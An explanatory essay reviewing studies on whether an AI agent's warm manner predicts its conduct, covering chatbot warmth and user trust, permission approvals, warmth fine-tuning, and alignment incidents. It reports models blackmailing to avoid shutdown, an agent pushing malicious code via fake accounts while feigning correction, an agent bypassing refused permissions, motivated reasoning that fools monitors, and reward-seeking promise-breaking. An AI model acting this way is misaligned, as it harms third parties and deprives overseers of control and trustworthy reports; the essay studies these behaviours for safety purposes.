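In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some people were shown "Asian elephants" as the chatbot's answer.

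The researchers randomly assigned each person to a neutral or a warm chatbot, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

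When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds (p = .030). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an effect of 0.72 multiplies them by e^0.72, or about 2.05. Take someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time, which means odds of 1. With the warm chatbot their odds are 2.05, so their chance of accepting the answer is

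2.05 ÷ (1 + 2.05) ≈ 67%.

Someone who would accept it 20% of the time from the neutral chatbot would accept it about 34% of the time from the warm one. But the true effect could be tiny or very large. For someone who would accept it 50% of the time from the neutral chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the warm one runs from about 52% to about 80%.

Warmth had no other statistically significant effect. The next table gives all the estimates. Positive numbers mean the behaviour was more common with the warm chatbot.

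| Behaviour | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with wrong answers | +0.72 | .030 |
| Agreeing with right answers | +0.66 | .057 |
| Agreeing, all answers | +0.47 | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Answering correctly, all answers | +0.18 | .225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | −0.72 | .388 |
| Opening another AI source | +0.24 | .751 |
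| Opening any other web page | −0.59 | .502 |

People agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers without clearly getting more questions wrong, which may be because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one, and in such cases warmth would only change which wrong answer they chose.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, and only just missed significance. A simpler interpretation is that the warm tone made people a little more willing to agree with the chatbot whatever it said. That would help them when it was right and harm them when it was wrong, which fits the lack of any clear effect on overall accuracy.

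The result could also be a fluke. If warmth had no effect at all and the eight tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value as low as .030 would be about 22%. This calculation overstates the chance of a fluke, because the tests overlap and the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement. But the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Whether people checked the answers depended mainly on the individual. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to check, although the researchers measured this trust after the task, when the chatbot's answers might already have affected it.

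Yazan and colleagues suggest that when people's sources conflict, warmth affects which one they believe, without their noticing. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of 199 participants mentioned its warmth. Three liked it and four did not, including one who wrote that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But people often leave things out of a short written answer, so the fact that the other 192 didn't mention warmth is weak evidence that its influence was unconscious.

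### An assistant that argues with the experts

Warmth had nearly the opposite effect in a second experiment by the same researchers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to consider a flood barrier for an imaginary city. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

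They then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm. The warm version praised the user's questions and used a few emojis. The explanations were also either general or tailored to the person's job, studies or hobbies, which made four versions in total. Afterwards, people decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

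| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who changed to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The neutral assistant with the general explanation was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone made it 7 to 8 points less persuasive, depending on the statistical model, and tailoring alone had about the same effect. Adding both restored most of the lost persuasiveness. Averaged over general and tailored explanations, warmth made no significant difference (−1.9 points, 95% confidence interval −6.5 to 2.8).

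People's decisions barely depended on which version of the assistant they used. With every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. An assistant could evidently turn people against expert advice without a warm tone.

This influence wasn't necessarily overreliance, because the researchers designed the scenario so that neither side was right. A yes-or-no decision is also an imprecise measure, because someone can lose seven points of confidence in the experts and still make the same choice.

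Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have had an advantage because it seemed cold but competent, which could help when the task is to judge a budget. Praise may also have reminded people that the assistant was trying to persuade them, much as Reani and colleagues suggested that an emotional tone might remind investors of a sales pitch. Neither explanation has direct support. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for readability.

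Warmth also had no detectable effect on how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant or how honest and unbiased they thought it was. This counts against the theory that warmth makes people less cautious by raising their trust.

### Warm and warmer

Both experiments compared a chatbot that people found fairly warm with one they found warmer. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, people rated the warmth of the "neutral" chatbot at an average of 4.78 in the first experiment and 4.49 in the second. They rated the warm versions at 5.66 and 5.41.

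This matters because people might relax as soon as a chatbot seems pleasant, and more praise might add nothing. Neither experiment could detect such an effect. A curt chatbot, or one that only printed its answer and a source, would have been a better comparison.

The experiments also tested a narrow kind of warmth. Praise and emojis are friendly but not deferential, and neither experiment varied deference. The researchers did not retrain their models to be warm, and such retraining can itself make answers less accurate.

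### Liking an agent and following it

People can prefer a humanlike agent and still be less likely to follow its advice. Georgia Tech describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they switched to its answer. In the second, participants heard an agent's advice on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant charges too little. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more.

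Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, here meaning the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. On this view, an agent that seems human loses some of a machine's authority. In the third experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Over time, people cooperated less with the humanlike agent, while their cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. In the fourth experiment, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

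Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how strong these results are. They fit the Clemson experiment, in which students relied more on a rude aid than on a polite one. But they conflict with the robot dog experiment, in which the dog's attentiveness led students to copy more of its wrong answers when it had searched badly. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse advice.

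Georgia Tech presents people's greater obedience as a benefit, and for a robotic guide dog it may be. When an agent makes mistakes, it is sometimes better for people to obey it less. Whether the trivia result is good or bad for safety depends on whether the answers people ignored were wrong or right.

People may also become wary of a friendly agent that agrees with them too much. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four AI agents. Each agent either kept its opinion or shifted it towards the user's, and used either a complimentary or a neutral tone.

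When the agent both paid compliments and changed its opinion, people became more sceptical and the conversation felt less genuine, apparently because they took the compliments as a warning sign. The change of opinion was less noticeable when the agent used a neutral tone, and many people found the agent more authentic.

A neutral manner could therefore hide the more serious problem. Suppose the agent begins to list the setup script's risks, but drops the subject when the programmer replies that the script looks fine. If the agent also gushes about the programmer's good judgement, the programmer may notice that something is off, but a businesslike "Agreed, proceeding" gives no such hint. However, Sun and Wang studied opinions about a technology, where changing one's mind can be reasonable, and measured how people saw the agent, not what people let it do.

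People may also become suspicious of a warm agent when its goals conflict with their own. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 290 people talked to an AI agent in one of five such situations. In two, they negotiated their salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to withhold the truth. In one of these, a sales agent had an incentive to sell a more expensive product by keeping quiet about whether it suited the customer.

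The researchers used instructions to vary how warm and polite the agent's tone was. In one scenario, the agent tried to set up a professional connection while hiding that the parties' interests did not match. In that scenario, a warmer tone led people to rate the agent as less truthful and to give lower ratings for how well they had achieved their own goals. However, a language model that scored the same conversations rated goal achievement higher with the warm agent.

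The people who doubted that agent were right, since it did have something to hide. But the effect appeared in only one scenario, each combination of scenario and agent had only about a dozen people, and the method does not provide ordinary significance tests. The instruction to be warm may have changed what the agent said as well as how it said it.

Cohen and colleagues also ran 2,000 conversations in which a language model played both the agent and the user. In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the largest effects. With real people, the agent's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it displayed its reasoning. Developers therefore can't rely on simulated users to learn how a persona affects real ones.

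### Uncertainty, second opinions and knowing about AI

Some deferential wording, such as beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but", makes people rely on a system less. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people were less inclined to trust the system and agreed with its answers less often when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

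Less agreement with an agent is an improvement only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones. An agent that expresses doubt at random would lead its users to reject good advice as well as bad. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could search the web, and those searches improved their answers. Even so, people with access to the AI were less accurate overall than people without it.

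The evidence for telling people to get a second opinion is weaker than it first appears. In the six-question experiment, people who made more use of other AI tools gave more correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did, so people who consult several tools may just be better at finding answers. Opening ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy.

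The two experiments gave conflicting results on knowledge of AI. In the first, people who said they understood terms related to chatbots and AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, though they weren't more likely to check it. In the flood experiment, people who rated their knowledge highly were more likely to side with the assistant against the experts, even though they thought it less honest and more biased. Both experiments relied on self-rated knowledge, which may partly measure confidence.

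### What practitioners check before they approve

Chatbot experiments measure whether people accept what an AI system tells them. For agents, the more important decision is whether to let the system act. Interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues show how software practitioners make that decision.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some (31.8%) look mainly at one detail, such as the file named in the request, and about a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always notice or admit such a change.

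People's willingness to grant permission depends heavily on what it would allow the agent to do. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant a request that only involved reading, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Over two-thirds were less likely to allow deletion, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. More than three-quarters checked requests more closely if they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

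The agent's manner doesn't appear among the reasons practitioners gave. The closest reason is trust in the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation, which 57.0% of practitioners said made them more likely to grant a request. This is some evidence that tone matters less than the action and its setting. But the researchers built the survey from the interviews, so it would not have listed a factor that no interviewee raised. People may also be unaware that a polite request affects them, or reluctant to say so.

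An agent's requests for permission can guarantee little. One interviewee was debugging with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. This isn't necessarily misconduct, because an agent may find a harmless route to the same goal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals.

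Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. This was within its permissions but went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that users should be able to rule out an entire approach as well as a single command.

### Asking every time, reviewing automatically or writing rules

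In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In the experiment, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through one day of emails, appointments and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

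One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed some and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules before the day began, telling the agent to go ahead, ask or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | People | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked |
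|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added some people to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

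The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the user and blocked none itself, so the 53.9% in the table consists entirely of human refusals. Its benefit was to remove eight unnecessary requests. Another reviewer might miss some overreach or refuse it outright.

The rules failed mostly because of the option to ask, which people chose for 114 of their 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to them during the day. The agent attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group. The rules blocked 31, let 15 through automatically and returned the other 199 to the users, who approved 133.

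Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who wrote rules approved the agent's requests so much more often. Part of the difference arises because people who had forbidden a category of action were never asked about it. But this can't explain the whole result, because more overreach went ahead in this group even counting the actions their rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

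Approving overreach can be reasonable. One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Among people whose approval was required for every action, 88% allowed it. Excluding that call lowers their approval rate for overreach from 40% to about 32%. Other approvals are harder to defend. The rules sent 56 overreaching actions back to people who had said beforehand that the agent should never take actions of that kind, and those people approved 24 of them.

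When a deferential agent asks before every action, its user has the chance to stop it. But people in Yan's experiment who had that chance every time still let through about two in five overreaching actions, even with clear, plain-language descriptions and only 18 decisions to make.

### An experiment on persona and permission

None of these studies varies an agent's persona and then measures which actions people approve. Yan gave every group the same neutral descriptions, and Salerno and colleagues asked people about their habits. The experiments on warm chatbots measured answers, opinions and checking. The effect of a polite persona on permissions matters most for agents, but it remains a guess.

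Yan's simulated day would be a good basis for a test. Researchers could give everyone the same 18 actions and change only the wording around them. One factor would be friendliness and the other deference, which gives four versions of the agent:

- plain ("Delete old timesheet. Allow or refuse?")
- friendly ("Nearly done, and it's looking great! Delete old timesheet?")
- deferential ("May I delete the old timesheet? I'm happy to leave it if you'd prefer.")
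- friendly and deferential.

Before the main experiment, the researchers should check that people rate the plain version near or below the middle of a warmth scale. Otherwise, the experiment could again compare a warm version with a warmer one.

All four versions also have to give the same facts and reasons, because reasons alone can sway people. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant to share their personal data. Some of the assistant's requests included data it did not need. People shared such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was not. If a polite agent also explained why it needed a file, higher approval could come from the explanation rather than the politeness.

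The main outcome would be the share of overreaching actions that people approve. Researchers should also count approvals of necessary actions, to see whether a persona makes people more permissive in general (both rise equally) or worse at distinguishing the two (only approvals of overreaching actions rise). They should also ask people how much harm they expect from these actions, to separate a change in perceived risk from reluctance to refuse.

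Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose people approve 40% of overreach from the plain agent, as in Yan's first group, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 decisions

for each version. Each person makes seven such decisions, but a permissive person is likely to be permissive throughout, so seven decisions from one person tell researchers less than one decision from each of seven people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, which is only an assumption, the number rises to

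384 × (1 + 6 × 0.3) ≈ 1,075 decisions,

or about 154 people for each version. That makes roughly 600 people for all four, which is more than in either experiment by Yazan and colleagues but well within the range of online research.

The results would be more useful if half the participants saw raw commands instead of plain descriptions, because tone may matter most when people can't judge the action. The researchers could also pay participants a bonus and reduce it whenever someone lets an unwanted action through, so that a careless approval costs them money.

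If people expected less harm from the friendly or deferential versions and approved their overreach more often, this would be direct evidence that an agent's manner makes people underestimate its risks and act on that mistake. If they approved overreach more often but expected the same amount of harm, they would be finding it hard to say no, and better information about risk would not help them much. If neither changed, developers could choose an agent's tone for other reasons and concentrate on limiting what it can do.

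## Whether a friendly manner predicts what an agent does

An agent's manner would be a fair sign of its conduct if the same training made it both pleasant and careful. Researchers can test for this link by changing a model's manner and checking whether its reliability also changes, or by comparing what an agent says with what it does.

### Five models trained to be warmer

The best evidence on changing a model's manner comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. They balanced the selection across several kinds of request and included refusals so that the training would not teach the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

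OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. The instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required each new reply to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and read as if the writer were talking to a trusted friend. It also had to keep all the facts, stay about as long as the original and contain no emojis.

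Ibrahim and her co-authors fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen and two sizes of Meta's Llama. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes. They asked both versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

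The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, adjusted for model and task, was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, but the average increases in its results range from about 5 to 12, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions.

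The team's summary of the paper gives an example of the errors. Most models will confirm that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, it shrank to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London", their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

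Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The training process itself therefore probably did not cause the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points.

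Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a smaller and less consistent effect, but it still lowered Qwen's score by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Refusal is the study's closest measure of conduct, and it shows no sign that warm models are more willing to help someone do harm. Warmth training seems to have left most of the models' knowledge intact but made them less willing to say something unwelcome.

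Warmth could therefore mislead users both by making a model err more often and by making users accept more of its errors. In an invented example, a model gives wrong answers 12% of the time and users accept half of them, so 6% of its answers mislead someone. Warmth training might raise the error rate to 19.4%. If the warm tone also raised acceptance from 50% to 67%, as the estimate from Yazan and colleagues' quiz implies, about 13% of answers would mislead someone, more than double the original share. Nobody has measured both effects in the same experiment.

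All five models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The tests also covered only answers, not actions. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist does. The study doesn't show that the friendlier of two products is usually less accurate. A company that is careful about its model's tone may also be careful about its accuracy, and users can't tell from the tone how the developer produced it.

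### Training for conversation and training for action

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Some of this later training rewards good replies in conversation, and some rewards results on tasks, such as code that passes its tests. If nearly all the safety training takes place in conversation, an agent may be very polite but have no comparable training in using tools safely.

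In 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers fictional dilemmas in which they could take harmful actions. Some, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the Claude models' behavior to their safety training, which was almost entirely chats without tools. Anthropic concluded that this training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but did not prepare models to act on their own.

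Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behaviour probably came from a gap in the training. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to that name. The researchers thought it less likely that the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or that bad behaviour had spread from training in other skills.

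The remedy also fits this explanation. Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat exercises but kept the users' requests the same, and the tools were of no use for those requests. Training on these versions substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas. The difference between talking and acting evidently mattered, but developers could narrow it.

### The attack on a real software project

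The most serious mismatch between words and actions occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models on hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they had internet access and ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

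In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent tried permitted methods first, and they failed. When a human reviewer objected to the code, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it, while trying to add the malicious code again. Deference includes accepting correction, which the agent did only in words. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

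The agent's messages did not alert the institute. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the agent had misunderstood the situation. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue the task with a simulated internet, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

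With about four additions, Mythos 5 correctly answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions, so in this experiment a reassuring answer did not help predict what it would do.

An explicit ban prevented most of the attacks that evidence about harm had failed to prevent. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. They rightly find those three attacks worrying, and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

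Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

In runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often claimed, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which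 would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

Such reasoning can also mislead software that monitors agents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier Anthropic incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's explanations made its actions seem legitimate.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

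To find out how common this conduct was, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
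| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of these rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as a game. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to finish and might have attacked more often in a longer test.

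Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where an attack is easy. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever delivered an attack in these scenarios, but both often attacked when the researchers put them in Mythos 5's position just before it attacked. XenoSpectrum reports that models that recognised the harm early attacked less, and that models almost never stopped once they had begun. An agent's behaviour in one situation is therefore an imperfect guide to its behaviour in another.

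Anthropic's own testing before release had led it to rate Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attacked far less often here. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says the newer models may simply have recognised that they were being tested.

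These experiments bear only indirectly on manner. They did not vary or measure friendliness, so they can't show that a warm agent is more dangerous than a cold one. But an agent's direct answer about whether a particular action would hurt someone is far more specific than a pleasant tone. If that answer fails to predict whether the agent takes the action, it would be surprising if its tone did.

A hacking exercise is also an unusual setting, because it rewards attacks and the institute had switched off safeguards that apply to ordinary users. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search for serious incidents of this kind. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models at work, from hacking tests, training exercises and other sources. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.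 This suggests that such incidents are rare overall, but it doesn't show how often models misuse a chance to reach the internet, because they probably had no such chance in most of the records.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Most friendly agents may well behave safely most of the time, so a user who assumes that a friendly agent is safe would usually be right, but the agent's friendliness is not the reason it behaves safely.

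### Pleasing a grader and serving a user

An agent might behave well because it aims to do what its users want, or because it has learned what earns a high score in training. The two are hard to tell apart because both lead to the same behaviour as long as good behaviour scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

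The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A model that followed its developer's wishes would keep the promise more often when the leadership preferred honesty, while a reward-seeking model would keep it more often when the grader rewarded it.

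The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

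The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader would reward honesty, but nearly always broke it when it believed the opposite. Anyone who watched it only under the first condition would reasonably think it honest.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party, such as the user or the grader, and confirmed that the method identified that party. They also tested the effect of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by exploiting a faulty test. Training an open model from OpenAI to do this raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on open reward hacking also increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

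Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A coding agent could then be considerate in conversation because people liked that in chat, and cut corners in its code because passing the tests scored well in training. Training would have produced both habits, so the considerate manner would be sincere in that limited sense, but it would not help users predict that the agent would cut corners.

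However, OpenAI adds safety training before it releases a model, so these results don't show how the finished o3 behaves. They also come mostly from coding tasks. The invented documents may have had side effects. The earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

### The case for training character

Developers who train a model's character can't write a rule for every situation an agent will meet, so they need it to behave well in situations nobody foresaw. People with good character do this fairly reliably. The developers can reasonably argue that if a model can learn a coherent good character, its manner and conduct should both come from that character, so one would be evidence of the other.

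In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how this could work. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would say, a little like an author who has to understand the characters in a story. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Each training example teaches a behaviour and also makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would behave that way.

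Some of the best evidence for this theory is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if the training suggests that the Assistant is the kind of character who would sabotage someone's code than if a model learns only separate habits. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, presumably because writing it no longer implied bad intent. Training a model in one good habit might similarly improve its other behavior.

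Studies of models' internal workings also support the theory. Researchers have found patterns of activity that represent traits, such as sycophancy and secrecy, of people a model reads about. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns makes the Assistant show that trait.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character, values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether teaching such principles improves conduct. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after different types of extra training.

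| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Chats advising users about the users' own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the strongest evidence that good behavior in conversation can carry over to actions. In those chats, the model used no tools and only gave thoughtful advice about someone else's dilemma, but it then behaved much better when it had to act. Separately, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

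But the improvement must have come mostly from the quality of the reasoning in the chats, not from their friendly form. To prepare the chats, Claude wrote a first answer to each user and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the chats were still helpful conversations about difficult situations, but the model trained on them misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

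This helps reconcile the case for character training with the results on warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues changed how the replies sounded and tried to keep their content the same, while Kutasov and colleagues changed the principles behind the advice. On the persona selection theory, both changes could alter the Assistant's character, but in different directions. A model that learns to validate everyone's feelings may become more like a friend who avoids saying anything upsetting, while one that learns to explain why it would be wrong to deceive a colleague may become more like someone who wouldn't do it.

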